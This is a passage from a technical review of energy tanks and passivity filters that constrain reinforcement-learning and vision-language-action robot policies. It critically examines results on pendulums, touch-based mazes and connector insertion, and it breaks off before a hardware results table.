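A rod balanced upright with no torque earns 1 per step, and one hanging still earns 1/3. Swinging up a rod of 1 kg and 1 m takes at least about 9.8 J, the gain in potential energy, so no agent could learn the task with a smaller energy budget.

### Why the tank hides information from the agent

Reinforcement learning algorithms usually rely on the Markov property, which means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A tank breaks this property because its level depends on everything the agent has done since the episode began, and the agent doesn't observe that level. The agent can command the same torque at the same rod angle and speed in two episodes, and the motor will push in one but do nothing in the other because the tank is empty. Without the Markov property, most algorithms lose their proof that training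 converges to the best policy. *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* notes the same problem for passivity filters in general, since the same action can have different outcomes depending on the state of the filter.

Zanella and colleagues describe two remedies. The first is to add the tank's level to the agent's observations, but the agent may then need retuning to perform as well, and the policy would also need a tank reading after training. The second is to end the episode as soon as the tank runs out and start the next one with a full tank. They chose the second, and say that it restores the Markov property without changing the agent's observations or reward.

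*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) casts doubt on that claim. It studies episodes that end after a fixed number of steps. If an agent doesn't observe the remaining time, the same state is sometimes followed by more reward and sometimes by the end of the episode, and the agent learns an inaccurate average of the two. In one example, an agent on a grid has three moves to reach a goal and receives a small penalty for each move. Without observing the remaining time, it always heads for the nearest goal, even one too far away to reach, whereas an agent that observes the time learns to stay put in such cases.

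The energy left in a tank plays the same role as the time left in an episode. Ending the episode when the tank is empty avoids steps with a dead motor, but the agent still can't observe how close the episode is to ending, so it might start a swing that it doesn't have the energy to finish. Only adding the tank's level to the observations fully restores the Markov property.

The pendulum agent learned the task anyway, probably because a policy that uses less energy than its budget allows rarely triggers the cut-off. In Pardo and colleagues' tests, the conflict often grew as the agents got better at walking without falling, because they reached the time limit more often, and some stopped improving.

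Ending episodes early also restricts the choice of reward. With a reward of −1 per step, an agent that drained its tank in 10 steps would score −10 and one that lasted all 500 steps would score −500, so the agent would learn to waste energy. The reward must therefore never be negative, so that an agent that empties its tank loses the reward it could still have earned. Apart from the small torque penalty, this loss is the agent's only incentive to save energy. *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* criticises the method because the agent learns passivity only indirectly and because the tank does not limit power.

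### What the pendulum agents learned

Zanella and colleagues trained five agents with the tank and five without, each with a different random seed. All had the same settings and trained for 500,000 steps, or just under three hours of motion. They set the tank's budget to the most energy that the agent without a tank used in any of 100 episodes after training.

Agents trained with and without the tank both reached an average return, or total reward, of almost 2,500. An episode has 500 steps and the reward never exceeds 1 per step, so this figure must cover a training epoch of 2,500 steps, and it is close to the maximum. Both groups balanced the rod with the same position error. The agents trained with the tank moved more smoothly and used less energy, but they took longer to learn because episodes that ended early interrupted their exploration.

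During training, the agents without a tank used up to almost 50 times as much energy as those with one. Much of that gap arises because an episode ends when the energy budget runs out, so it reflects the energy the tank withheld more than how efficient the agents had become. The lower consumption after training is better evidence that the tank changed the policy. The experiment compares a single budget with no budget, so it doesn't show how much energy a tighter one would save or at what point learning would fail. It also doesn't include agents trained with a stronger energy penalty in the reward, which might have learned to use as little energy without a tank.

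To choose the budget, Zanella and colleagues first had to train an agent without a tank. On a physical robot, that training would allow the uncontrolled energy that the tank is meant to prevent, so the budget would have to come from a simulation or a guess.

Training inside a tank doesn't make the network itself passive, despite the paper's title, *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics*. The agent has learned to use less energy in the situations it met during training, but without the tank nothing limits how much it uses in a new one. The passivity proof covers the policy only while the tank is running.

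The pendulum also touches nothing except its pivot, so the experiment can't show whether training inside a tank makes contact more stable. *Passivity-based Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the code release that accompanies the paper, lets others train policies in the same way. The journal version lists tests on real robots, during and after training, as work in progress. The University of Twente has advertised a student project to run experiments with two new actuators.

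## Reinforcement-learning policies in contact under energy and power limits

The pendulum agents of 2023 learned under the limits of an energy tank, but they had no contact with their surroundings. *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (2025), by Heng Zhang, Gokhan Solak, Sebastian Hjorth and Arash Ajoudani, studies a task that consists almost entirely of contact. A Franka arm has to find its way out of a maze it cannot see, and it can locate the walls only by bumping into them and sliding along them.

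The arm runs under impedance control, and the policy varies the stiffness during the task, letting the arm press firmly at one moment and give way at the next. The policy can add energy by stiffening the virtual spring while it is stretched, or by moving the spring's target ahead of the hand, which the policy must do to make the arm travel.

### Four combinations of training and filtering

Energy can be limited while the policy learns, while it runs, or both. In training, Zhang and colleagues add energy constraints, which count against the agent when it uses too much. At deployment they can place a passivity filter, a wrapper of the kind described earlier, between the policy and the motors. They compare all four combinations:

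| | No filter at deployment | Filter at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained without energy constraints** | Nothing limits the energy | The filter limits a policy that never learned to save energy |
| **Trained with energy constraints** | The policy tends to stay within the limits, without a guarantee | The filter guards a policy that should rarely need it |

The constraints are either an energy budget in joules or a power limit in watts, like the valves that engineers had been adding to energy tanks since 2018.

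Each trained policy was tested on three random seeds, with 100 episodes per seed. The policy trained without constraints succeeded in all 300 episodes. The success rate was 99.3% with an energy budget of 8 J and 91.3% with 4 J. When a power limit was added, the average success rate fell to 62%, with a standard deviation of 40.1 percentage points.

Since no seed can score above 100, a deviation that large means one seed must have succeeded in about 20 episodes or fewer, while the other two averaged more than 80. If each seed was a separate training run, training with a power limit worked fairly well twice and mostly failed once. Three runs are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

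The log for this policy contains only seven violations of the energy limits, far fewer than its failures, so in most failed episodes the arm stayed within its limits and still did not get through the maze. A plausible reason is that a power limit penalises contact much more than an energy budget does. A knock of 20 N at 0.1 m/s delivers 2 W, but if it lasts 10 ms it uses only 0.02 J. An agent can avoid the penalty by hardly pushing, but the arm then makes little progress in a maze that it explores by touch.

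### What the filter changes

For deployment, Zhang and colleagues set the filter to an energy budget of 6 J and a power limit of 0.5 W, so the budget lasts at least 12 s. The power limit is strict for an arm that has to push along walls. A hand moving at 5 cm/s can push with at most 10 N along its path, and one moving at 10 cm/s with at most 5 N.

The filter can freeze the stiffness, keeping its current value when the policy commands a higher one. Suppose the target is 2 cm ahead of the hand and the policy commands an increase from 300 to 800 N/m, which would add 0.1 J to the spring. If the filter freezes the stiffness, the arm continues to pull with 6 N instead of 16 N, and no energy enters through the stiffness. The robot guide dog used the same remedy.

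Freezing does not limit the energy that comes from moving the target. The filter also multiplies the joint torques by a factor α between 0 and 1, which limits the total power from all sources. If the arm is about to push with 10 N at 0.1 m/s, which is 1 W, a 0.5 W limit requires α = 0.5.

### How the scoring favours the filter

A run that breaks an energy limit counts as a failure in this study, even if the arm gets out of the maze. The rule makes sense if the limit stands for a real hazard, but it complicates the comparison between filtered and unfiltered policies. If an unfiltered policy escapes in 95 of 100 runs but breaks the limit in 40 of those, it scores 55. A filter that enforces the limit might slow the arm so that it escapes in only 90 runs, but the score would rise to 90 because none of those runs would break the limit.

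Part of the filter's gain therefore follows from the definition of success. Separate counts of escapes and violations would show how large that part is, and also how much the filter hinders escape, which a combined score hides. The same caution applies to the training results. The unconstrained policy had a perfect score, so none of its runs counted as violations, probably because no limit applied to it. The 26 failures under the 4 J budget may include runs in which the arm escaped after using more than 4 J.

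The tests on the real arm show that policies trained this way can get it through a physical maze, but they add little else. Zhang and colleagues ran each policy three times, and the only failure came from the unconstrained policy. The paper is unclear about whether the filter was on during that run. A policy that succeeds 70% of the time would complete all three runs about a third of the time, so a difference of one run is almost no evidence of which policy is more reliable.

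### Scaling the damping along with the push

The factor α scales the impedance controller's whole torque, including the virtual damper's torque. The passivity proof still holds, because a damper multiplied by α is still a damper. But whenever the filter limits the part of the controller that adds energy, it also weakens the part that removes energy.

Suppose the hand slides along a wall at 0.2 m/s. The virtual spring pulls it forward with 20 N and a damper of 50 N·s/m holds it back with 10 N, so the motors deliver 2 W in that direction. The hand is also bouncing away from the wall at 0.1 m/s, and in that direction the damper resists with 5 N and absorbs 0.5 W. The net power is 1.5 W, so bringing this total down to the limit of 0.5 W requires an α of one third.

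The forward push drops from 10 N to 3.3 N, as intended. The damping force also drops, from 5 N to 1.7 N, as though the damping coefficient were only 17 N·s/m, so the hand bounces for longer. The more power the policy commands, the smaller α becomes and the less damping remains.

If the filter scaled only the spring force, it could reduce the spring's pull to 15 N. The motors would then push forward with a net 5 N and still resist the bounce with 5 N, for the same total of 0.5 W. In this example, the arm would get more push and more damping under the same limit. The optimiser described earlier goes further by changing only the force along the direction of motion.

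### Why the filter stays out of training

Zhang and colleagues switch the filter on only after training because the agent does not observe the filter's state, a problem the pendulum agents also had. The agent might request a stiffness of 800 N/m in the same place in two episodes and get 800 in one and 300 in the other, depending on that state. An energy constraint avoids this because the arm always carries out the command, and only the agent's score changes.

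Leaving the filter out of training also has a drawback, because the policy learns with an arm that always takes on the commanded stiffness, and at deployment the arm may not. If the filter freezes the stiffness in a tight corner, the policy is in a situation that training never included. Training under energy constraints reduces this risk, because a policy that stays within the limits seldom triggers the filter. This is the best argument for combining constrained training with the filter, but it requires a training method that reliably produces such policies, and the method did not do so with the power limit.

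Piccinelli, Meli and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Reinforcement Learning with Optimal Control for Safe Convergence in Cyber–physical Systems*, divide the work in the same way. During training, a virtual energy tank only supplies a cost, and at deployment it cuts the command if it runs low. They adjust the weight of the cost automatically. If J is the expected reward, J_C the expected energy cost and d the highest cost allowed, the agent learns to maximise

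(J − λ·J_C) / (1 + λ),

and after each batch of experience the program updates the weight λ by

λ ← max(0, λ + κ·(J_C − d)),

where κ is a small step size. Suppose d is 5, κ is 0.1, and the average cost in a batch is 9. The weight then rises by 0.4. It goes on rising until the cost comes down to 5, and it falls back towards zero while the cost is lower. When λ is zero, the agent only pursues the reward. When λ is 1, energy and reward count equally.

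The constraint applies to an average, so a policy can satisfy it and still use far too much energy in a single run. This is why the tank is used at deployment. Piccinelli and colleagues also point out that the tank gives only simple stability, which keeps the system from diverging but doesn't bring it to its goal. A robot whose tank has just emptied may be stable but far from where it should be.

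Near the goal, Piccinelli and colleagues switch to a second controller, a linear quadratic regulator, which calculates the best feedback from a linear model of the system. They apply it to a cart that has to balance a pole, where the upright pole is a known resting state and its motion nearby is easy to model. On a real cart, they report that the pole reached its target despite errors in the model, and that large disturbances did not make the system diverge. They also tested a six-jointed arm in simulation. The guarantee of reaching the goal comes from the regulator, which requires a known goal and a model of the dynamics around it. A robot feeling its way through an unknown maze lacks both, so contact tasks like Zhang and colleagues' have only the tank's weaker guarantee.

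### Movement primitives with a tank in the loop

Huang and colleagues, whose look-ahead rule for torque came up in the last section, keep the energy tank on during both training and deployment. Their policy shapes a whole path, described by a movement primitive. Most reinforcement-learning policies instead choose a new command at every step, which tends to make the motion jerky.

A movement primitive builds a path by adding up a fixed set of smooth bumps, each centred on a different moment of the movement. The path depends only on the weight of each bump. Because the bumps are smooth, the motion is smooth whatever weights the policy chooses. Raising one weight bends one stretch of the path and leaves the rest nearly unchanged. The policy starts from a typical set of weights, learned from demonstrations or earlier runs, and adds corrections. If the arm touches something, the program can also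 shift the weights so that the path passes through the point of contact. An impedance controller then makes the arm follow the path.

The tank scales the controller's command. With F as the commanded force, v as the measured velocity, E as the energy left in the tank and Δt as the length of a control step, the program calculates

p = |F·v|
α = min(1, P_max/p, E/(p·Δt))

and sends α·F to the arm. It then subtracts α·p·Δt from the tank.

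A command of 60 N at 0.5 m/s requires 30 W. Under a power limit of 20 W, α is 2/3 and the arm pushes with 40 N. If the tank has only 0.05 J left and a step lasts 10 ms, the tank can supply at most 5 W during that step, so α is 1/6 and the arm pushes with 10 N, which empties the tank. Like Benzi and colleagues' ISO tank, the rule scales the whole command, including forces that use no energy.

The update never adds energy, so an empty tank stays empty for the rest of the run. α is then zero for every command, even when the hand is at rest, so the arm can no longer push, hold its position or brake.

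### Charging the tank for braking

Most tanks described so far let braking commands through, but here the program computes power as p = |F·v|, which ignores its sign. If the hand moves at 0.5 m/s and the controller tries to stop it with 60 N, the rule treats this as 30 W of output. It cuts the braking force to 40 N and still draws energy from the tank.

If the hand has an effective mass of 4 kg, it has 0.5 J of kinetic energy at 0.5 m/s, and stopping it takes that much energy from the tank. If the tank holds only 0.3 J, the brakes remove 0.3 J and then the program sets the command to zero. The hand still has 0.2 J and continues at about 0.32 m/s until friction or an obstacle stops it.

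The arm remains passive in this example. The program deducts at least as much energy from the tank as the controller puts into the arm, so the environment can never extract more than the initial budget. This rule is stricter than passivity requires, which makes the arm less safe because it can lose braking when it needs it. In Zhang and colleagues' filter, α weakens the damping while the motors drive the arm forward. Huang and colleagues' rule can also weaken a command that only brakes.

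A simple remedy could be for the program to set α to 1 and deduct nothing from the tank when F·v is negative. Zanella and colleagues' tank already did this for the door-opening policy, and it didn't refill either.

### Pushing boxes and sliding through another maze

Huang and colleagues trained their policies in simulation and ran them on a Franka Panda arm, sending commands 100 times a second. In the first task, the arm pushes a small box across a table with a paddle. They compared four policies in simulation, using movement primitives or step-by-step velocity commands, each with and without the energy tank. The movement-primitive policy with the tank learned fastest and most steadily, and kept peak power lowest. Without the tank, it learned quickly but sometimes got worse again. The step-by-step policy learned more slowly with the tank and was the least stable of the four without it.

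On the real table, movement primitives again gave the smoothest motion, although the step-by-step policies sometimes got slightly further. The boxes weighed 50 g and 80 g. At the highest friction in the simulations, keeping the heavier one moving takes only about half a newton. The task tests how smoothly the arm pushes but puts little demand on an energy budget.

The second task is a maze about 1 m long, with corridors 5 to 6 cm wide, turns of 20 to 45 degrees and height changes of up to 4 cm. The policies had practised only in straight corridors, and like Zhang and colleagues' arm they had no map or camera. Both policies in this comparison used the tank with the same power budget:

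| Average on the real maze | Movement primitives | Step-by-step velocities |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 89% | 60% |
| Peak contact force (95th percentile) | 8.5 N | 11.2 N |
| Jerk (abruptness of the motion) | 1.85 m/s³ | 2.70 m/s³ |
| Time above the power limit | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| Continuity of contact (0 to 1) | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Progress within the time allowed (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.76 |

Success here perhaps means moving through the maze without a safety violation. It can't mean reaching the exit within the time allowed, because 89% of the runs succeeded, and average progress would then be at least 0.89 instead of 0.70. The step-by-step policy covered slightly more of the maze but succeeded less often, so, as in Zhang and colleagues' study, a higher success rate doesn't have to mean that the arm got further.

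Because both policies had a tank, the table shows the benefit of movement primitives but not the benefit of the tank. Huang and colleagues also found that frequent interventions by the tank made the step-by-step policy hesitant and inefficient, whereas the tank was more of a backstop for the smoother policy. Zhang and colleagues left their filter out of training to avoid this kind of problem. A policy that chooses a whole path at the start of an episode always does so with a full tank, so being unable to observe the tank's level should affect it less. The advantage is only partial here, because the policy also corrects its weights during the episode without observing that level.

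The arm exceeded the power limit for 2.3% of the time even with the tank on, or almost half a second in a 20 s run. The tank scales the force that the controller commands, while the overload figure uses the force at the wrist, which probably explains the excess. When a moving arm hits a wall, part of the wrist force comes from the arm's momentum, and scaling the command can't remove that part. Huang and colleagues describe the power budget as reliably enforced, which is true of the command but only approximately true of the contact. They don't give the value of the limit, so it is hard to judge how strict it was or to compare it with Zhang and colleagues' 0.5 W.

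### Other policies on real arms

Some teams have combined energy limits with policies that learn from human demonstrations instead of rewards. *Intent-guided Adaptive Stiffening for Visuomotor Policies under Unknown Resistance* reports one of the larger hardware tests. A Franka arm had to unscrew a bottle cap and push a nut along a groove at six levels of resistance, two of them harder than any in the demonstrations. The arm succeeded in 52% of 60 trials with fixed stiffness, and in 90% with an added layer that stiffened it in the direction of the policy's motion whenever it got stuck.

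The layer could stiffen only when an energy tank allowed it, but the tank never intervened. It started at 3 J with a reserve of 0.1 J, and its level never fell below 1.88 J. In the pushing task, the software caps the added stiffness at 2,000 N/m and the stretch of the virtual spring at 5 cm. Raising the stiffness from zero to its maximum could use at most 2.5 J, so the tank could not have run out during the first stiffening. The success therefore came from the stiffening, and the tank's effect on a policy remains untested here. A typical successful push took 65 s with the layer instead of 45 s, mostly because the layer waits before it acts and then stiffens slowly.

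The passivity proof in that paper assumes that the spring's target stays still during contact. In the trials, the policy kept moving the target. The 5 cm cap limits the energy this can add, but the tank does not count that energy.

*Flow with the Force Field* (2025) runs a policy trained entirely in simulation on a controller that is designed to be passive without an energy tank. The controller follows velocities and yields when something blocks it. On the real robot, the policy succeeded in 10 of 12 trials with this controller and in 8 of 12 with a classical impedance controller that follows positions. The difference showed up when the policy planned a path through the object. The classical controller tried to reach the positions on that path, while the passive one yielded. In successful trials, the passive controller put an average of 0.73 J into the object during contact, compared with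 0.84 J for the classical one. A difference of two trials in twelve could easily be chance, and the energy averages cover different sets of trials because they exclude failures. But these results give no sign that passivity made the robot worse at its task.

All these tests count successes, and some also measure forces or power. *Flow with the Force Field* measures the energy put into an object during contact. In 2026, Mühlbauer and colleagues measured how far a robot violated the passivity condition itself, but their robot was under shared control, with varying stiffness and no learned policy. They compared their own method with an energy tank with a capacity of 1 J and with a passivity observer and its damper.

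At start-up, the tank let through 0.036 J of excess energy and the observer 0.033 J, compared with 0.002 J for the proposed method. On impact, the excess rose to 1.17 J with the tank and 1.01 J with the observer. A 1 J tank can release 1 J more than it takes in, which may account for most of the 1.17 J. The observer starts with no such allowance but may have built one up before the impact. With the tank, the arm also moved quickly at start-up and chattered when the spring was stretched. These measurements suggest that a wrapper around a learned policy should come with a measured energy balance as well as a proof of passivity.

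## A vision-language-action model inserting a connector behind a passivity shield

A vision-language-action model can follow many written instructions, but it is much larger than the policies in the maze and box-pushing tests and takes longer to compute each output. *PaCo-VLA* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model to plug connectors into sockets. The model chooses the target and proposes how much mass, damping and stiffness the arm should have in contact, rather than commanding the arm's motion. A wrapper called a passivity shield then limits how much of each proposal takes effect.

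### A slow model and a fast contact

*UniFS* (2026) estimates that vision-language-action models can turn new images into commands only 1 to 10 times a second. *FAVLA* (2026) reports that, on a fast graphics card, one model's vision-language part takes about 47 ms and its action part about 27 ms. When the action part runs four times for each run of the vision-language part, a cycle takes about 155 ms. The actions then update 25.8 times a second, but the vision-language output updates only 6.5 times.

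Many models also output a batch of actions at once, which the robot carries out before it takes a new observation. According to *ForceFlow* (2026), the model π0.5 takes 81 ms to compute 50 actions. The robot performs 25 of them at 30 per second, so a new plan arrives about every 0.9 s.

Contact forces change much faster. Suppose an arm under stiff position control moves at 5 cm/s into a fixture with a stiffness of 20,000 N/m. The force rises at 1,000 N/s, so after 25 ms it reaches 25 N, the sideways force at which Cao and colleagues' robot stops. In that time, π0.5 would finish less than a third of one computation, while a 250 Hz controller would update six times.

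*Learning Physical Interaction* (2026), a survey of robots that learn from touch and force, suggests that a slow model is acceptable for understanding a scene and planning a long task, while force readings suit a fast loop because they consist of a few numbers that relate directly to the contact. PaCo-VLA divides the work this way. Its cameras deliver 10 images a second, its policy produces 50 proposals a second, and the shield and the contact controller run at 250 Hz without a graphics card. Each proposal therefore applies for about five control samples, and about five proposals in a row come from the same image.

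### Proposing compliance instead of motion

The model consists of OpenVLA-7B, an openly available vision-language-action model that Cao and colleagues left unchanged, and a small added network that they trained on 30 recorded episodes. Its output names the target, the stage of the task and whether the robot should recover from an error. It also contains 18 numbers, a mass M, a damping D and a stiffness K for each of three directions and three rotations. An admittance controller measures the contact force F and moves the hand according to

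M·v̇ + D·v + K·x = F,

where x and v are the hand's displacement and velocity relative to a reference point that can itself move.

Having the network output M and K makes the energy much easier to track. They describe a virtual mass and spring whose energy is ½Mv² + ½Kx², so the program can calculate how much energy any change of M or K would add. If the network output forces instead, nobody would know how much energy it should be storing.

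Other teams let a model set the compliance without such a limit on energy. *CompVLA* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that outputs a motion, a stiffness for each axis and a virtual displacement, which shifts the target into a surface so that the arm presses on it. At a stiffness of 500 N/m, for example, a target 2 cm behind the surface produces a force of 10 N. The controller comes from earlier work that proved it stable, but only for constant stiffness and no outside force. In *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a second model uses the images to choose the stiffness for an existing vision-language-action model.

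*Force2Act* (2026) argues that a force or stiffness learned from recorded values doesn't adapt when the contact behaves differently than it did in the demonstrations. PaCo-VLA had only 30 training episodes, so it could easily have this problem. Its shield can reject a stiffness outside the allowed range but cannot correct one within the range that is wrong for the task. The stiffening layer in the bottle-cap test avoids the problem by reacting to how far the arm lags behind the policy's command.

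### What the shield does to a proposal

The program first rejects any proposal that contains invalid numbers, refers to the wrong target or has expired. A proposal expires after 0.30 s, or 75 control samples. The program replaces a rejected proposal with a recovery schedule that adds no mass, raises the damping and lowers the stiffness, and it doesn't let the task advance to its next stage.

The program then clips each value to a fixed range: 0.1 to 10 for mass, 5 to 500 for damping and 0 to 2,000 for stiffness, in SI units. *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (2026) describes a similar step, in which a program moves the policy's proposed stiffness into an allowed set. PaCo-VLA's ranges are wide. At the maximum stiffness, its virtual spring pushes with 40 N when displaced by 2 cm.

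Next comes a check on sudden mass increases. If the virtual mass grows at the rate Ṁ while the hand moves at v, its kinetic energy gains ½Ṁv² per second that nobody supplied. The damper removes Dv², so the increase is covered as long as 2D is at least Ṁ. With M′ for the mass in the previous sample and Δt for the sample time of 4 ms, the shield requires a little more on every axis:

2D − (M − M′)/Δt ≥ 4.

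Suppose the model proposes to raise the mass from 1 to 2 kg with a damping of 50 N·s/m. The mass would grow at 250 kg/s, so the program raises the damping to the required minimum of 127 N·s/m. If the model proposes 10 kg instead, even the maximum damping of 500 N·s/m is not enough. The program applies that damping and lets the mass grow only to about 5 kg in this sample. The mass can still reach 10 kg after three samples, or 12 ms.

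Raising the damping protects passivity but can increase the contact force. At a damping of 500 N·s/m, it takes a 25 N push to make the arm yield at 5 cm/s.

### Charging the tank for stiffness

The energy tank starts at 10 J, with a reserve of 0.5 J and a cap of 20 J. In every sample, the program adds the energy that the virtual damper has absorbed and then calculates a charge for the proposed change,

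A = ½·ΔM·v̄² + ½·ΔK·x̄²,

summed over the six axes. ΔM and ΔK are the increases in mass and stiffness, and decreases count as zero. x̄ and v̄ are upper bounds on the displacement and velocity, so the charge doesn't depend on where the hand is at that moment.

The program multiplies A by a safety factor of 1.2. If the tank holds that much energy above its reserve, the program applies the whole change. Otherwise it applies the largest fraction β of the change that the energy above the reserve allows.

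Suppose x̄ is 2 cm and the model proposes to raise the stiffness on one axis from 500 to 1,500 N/m. The virtual spring could gain 0.2 J, so the shield would withdraw 0.24 J from the tank. If the tank has 0.1 J above its reserve and the damper has absorbed nothing, β is 0.1/0.24, or about 0.42, and the stiffness rises to about 917 N/m. The remaining 583 N/m would require 0.14 J more. With a damping of 50 N·s/m, the damper absorbs that much in about 1.1 s if the hand moves at 5 cm/s, and in 28 s if it moves at 1 cm/s.

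The arm keeps any stiffness that the tank has already supplied the energy for, so an empty tank only prevents further increases. In Ferraguti and colleagues' design, by contrast, the arm loses its extra stiffness when the tank reaches its reserve.

However, β scales every part of the change. If the model proposes more stiffness along the socket and more damping across it, a β of 0.42 gives the arm only 42% of each increase, even though the added damping uses no energy. The recovery schedule is usually unaffected because lowering the stiffness uses no energy, so β stays at 1.

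The tank's initial 10 J could supply 39 increases like the one in the previous example before the tank reached its reserve, even if the damper added no energy. The tank would rarely limit a proposal unless x̄ and v̄ were large, and the list of default settings includes neither value. Cao and colleagues recorded β in every trial but do not report how often it fell below 1.

### The force monitor

A separate force monitor reduces the arm's speed to 40% when it measures 15 N sideways or a torque of 1 N·m, and stops the arm at 25 N or 2 N·m. It also adds up force over time, so a steady 12 N counts as an event after half a second. Finally, it reacts to a force that rises faster than 6,000 N/s, which at 250 Hz is a jump of 24 N from one sample to the next.

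In the earlier example of a stiff fixture, the force rises too slowly to count as an impact. It passes the lower limit after 15 ms and the upper limit after 25 ms, so the monitor has only two or three samples to slow the arm. The listed force limits apply to sideways forces, not to the push along the socket.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Let S be the energy of the virtual mass and spring plus the energy in the tank. The theorem states that for every sample k in which the robot keeps running,

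S_k − S_{k−1} ≤ F_k·v_k·Δt + ε_k,

whatever produced the proposal. F_k·v_k·Δt is the energy that the environment supplies during the sample, and ε_k is an error term. The theorem also states that the applied values stay within their ranges and satisfy the damping condition, and that the tank stays between its reserve and its cap.

The proof adds up two changes in energy. While the old mass, damping and stiffness apply, the virtual energy rises by at most F_k·v_k·Δt + ε_k minus what the damper absorbs, and the tank gains no more than the damper absorbs. When the new values replace them, the virtual energy rises by at most β·A and the tank loses 1.2·β·A. The total change is therefore at most the right-hand side of the inequality. The inequality holds without the damping condition because the tank already supplies the energy for every increase in mass.

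Some of the assumptions, such as a minimum damping above 2 and no coupling between axes, hold by design. Others depend on the robot, and a physical arm may violate them.

**Bounded displacement and velocity.** The shield deducts too little energy from the tank if the hand is further from the reference than x̄ or moves faster than v̄. At twice the assumed displacement, the spring gains four times the assumed energy, and the safety factor of 1.2 covers displacements only about 10% above x̄. A jammed connector that suddenly slips, or a person who bumps the arm, could push the hand past either bound.

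**A faithful sampled update.** The program calculates energy from one force and one velocity per sample, but both change between samples. The error term ε covers this difference, along with measurement errors and motors that reach their limits. Cao and colleagues define ε as whatever makes the inequality for the old values hold, so the inequality always holds, but it is useful only if the errors stay small. An error of 0.1 mJ in every sample would add up to 1.5 J per minute, and the theorem sets no limit on the sum.

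The energy balance is accurate only if the arm follows the commanded admittance. As in Ferraguti and colleagues' proof, S is the energy of the virtual mass and spring, not of the arm. If a 20 N force acts on the hand and its real speed differs from the calculated speed by 1 cm/s, the balance is wrong by 0.2 W. Friction, motor delays and flexible joints all cause such differences.

The theorem also leaves out the motion of the reference point, as the proof for the needle robot did. If the arm pushes with 10 N over the 16 mm of travel in the hardware test, it delivers 0.16 J that never passes through the tank, and it can repeat this indefinitely. *Demonstration Calibrated Port-Hamiltonian Retuning for Manipulation Policies* (2026) describes the same effect for learned policies in general. The shield therefore bounds the energy from changes in compliance, but not the total energy the robot can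 deliver.

### Passivity violations in the tests

Cao and colleagues generated 1,000 deliberately difficult compliance proposals and checked whether each satisfied the damping condition. Without the shield's projection step, which adjusts mass and damping, 50.5% violated the condition, compared with none with the projection.

The projection changes any proposal that would violate the condition, so a zero here confirms that the program implements its formula correctly. The figure of 50.5% depends on how difficult the proposals were. The check leaves out stiffness, which can also add energy, and it can be run without contact with a simulated or real object. Cao and colleagues do not report the excess energy at the port, which Mühlbauer and colleagues measured for their controllers.

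In a second test, Cao and colleagues compared six controllers on simulated connector insertion, with 192 trials each:

| Controller | Successful insertions | Safe trials | Passivity violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed admittance | 0% | 97.9% | 0 |
| Admittance changed by rules | 25.5% | 100% | 0 |
| Passivity observer | 25.0% | 99.0% | 0 |
| Energy tank | 26.0% | 99.5% | 0 |
| Force scheduling | 0% | 95.8% | 0 |
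| PaCo-VLA | 31.8% | 95.3% | 0 |

No controller violated sampled passivity, so passivity does not explain why some inserted more connectors or exceeded force limits less often. If the last column counts violations of the damping condition, the lack of violations is unsurprising, because a controller with constant mass satisfies that condition whenever its damping is at least 2 N·s/m. A fixed admittance therefore passes without a shield.

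PaCo-VLA inserted the connector in 61 of 192 trials and the plain energy tank did so in 50 of 192, a difference that chance could explain. But PaCo-VLA had 9 unsafe trials and the tank had 1. PaCo-VLA had the lowest safety rate of the six methods, even though all its proposals went through the shield.

### Safe forces and random proposals

Passivity doesn't limit contact force, as a further simulation shows. Cao and colleagues ran the same shield with random proposals in place of the model's, and only 79.2% of the 144 trials were safe. In the other 30, the force or torque reached the level at which the robot must stop, or the monitor ended the trial. The monitor may have worked as intended in some of these, but by the time it ends a trial, the force has already reached a level that the designers considered too high.

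The shield's settings allow a random proposal to set the stiffness to 2,000 N/m. With displacement limited to 2 cm, raising the stiffness from zero draws at most 0.48 J from the tank, so the tank normally permits it. The spring can then push with up to 40 N. Random proposals could be worse than anything a trained model outputs, but the shield is supposed to work whatever their source.

Cao and colleagues used the same group of simulations to test whether the model's understanding of the scene contributed to success. With live images and instructions, PaCo-VLA completed 141 of 144 trials, and a controller that was given the correct answers completed 143. Shuffling the instructions, masking the images, naming the wrong object and delaying the information each reduced the success rate to zero. In most of these failed trials, the robot stayed within all safety limits.

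The zero success rate in every altered condition probably partly reflects the benchmark, since a robot choosing among a few connectors at random would sometimes have picked the right one. The test therefore shows that success requires correct information from the model, but not how well the robot would cope with slightly wrong information. Success rates are also hard to compare across tests, since PaCo-VLA's own rate ranges from 24% to 98%.

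### What the projection did to direct policies

Cao and colleagues also tested policies that command motion directly, with and without a safety projection. Octo is a general-purpose robot policy, and Diffusion Policy and ACT learn movements from demonstrations. They ran OpenVLA in 1,200 simulated trials and each of the others in 144.

| Policy | Success without → with projection | Safe trials without → with projection |
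|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0% → 0.8% | 73.1% → 82.7% |
| Octo | 0% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
| Diffusion Policy | 1.4% → 1.4% | 99.3% → 100% |
| ACT | 6.9% → 8.3% | 100% → 100% |
| π0.5 | 26.4% → 26.4% | 87.5% → 95.8% |

The projection made OpenVLA and π0.5 safer and didn't reduce any policy's success rate, whereas Huang and colleagues saw hesitant motion when their tank often intervened. But the projection didn't make the policies much better at the task, and OpenVLA still had 208 unsafe trials.

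PaCo-VLA was safe in every trial of both comparisons. It succeeded in 24.1% of trials in the comparison with OpenVLA and 73.6% in the comparison with the other four. The direct policies had to produce the whole movement, without another program correcting their path or pushing along the socket. PaCo-VLA's proposals contain no movement, so its controller supplies it. The large gap in success may come mostly from this difference rather than from the shield.

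Results from a simulated wiping task also suggest that choosing the right target matters. PaCo-VLA and a controller that received only the compliance values both completed the planned path in all 144 trials, but PaCo-VLA wiped the instructed target in the instructed way in 140 of them, while the other controller did so in 9.

### Insertion on a real arm

The hardware test used an AUBO-i5, a six-jointed arm, with two cameras and a force sensor at the wrist. Cao and colleagues compared PaCo-VLA with a plain energy tank and with the same shield without the model's proposals:

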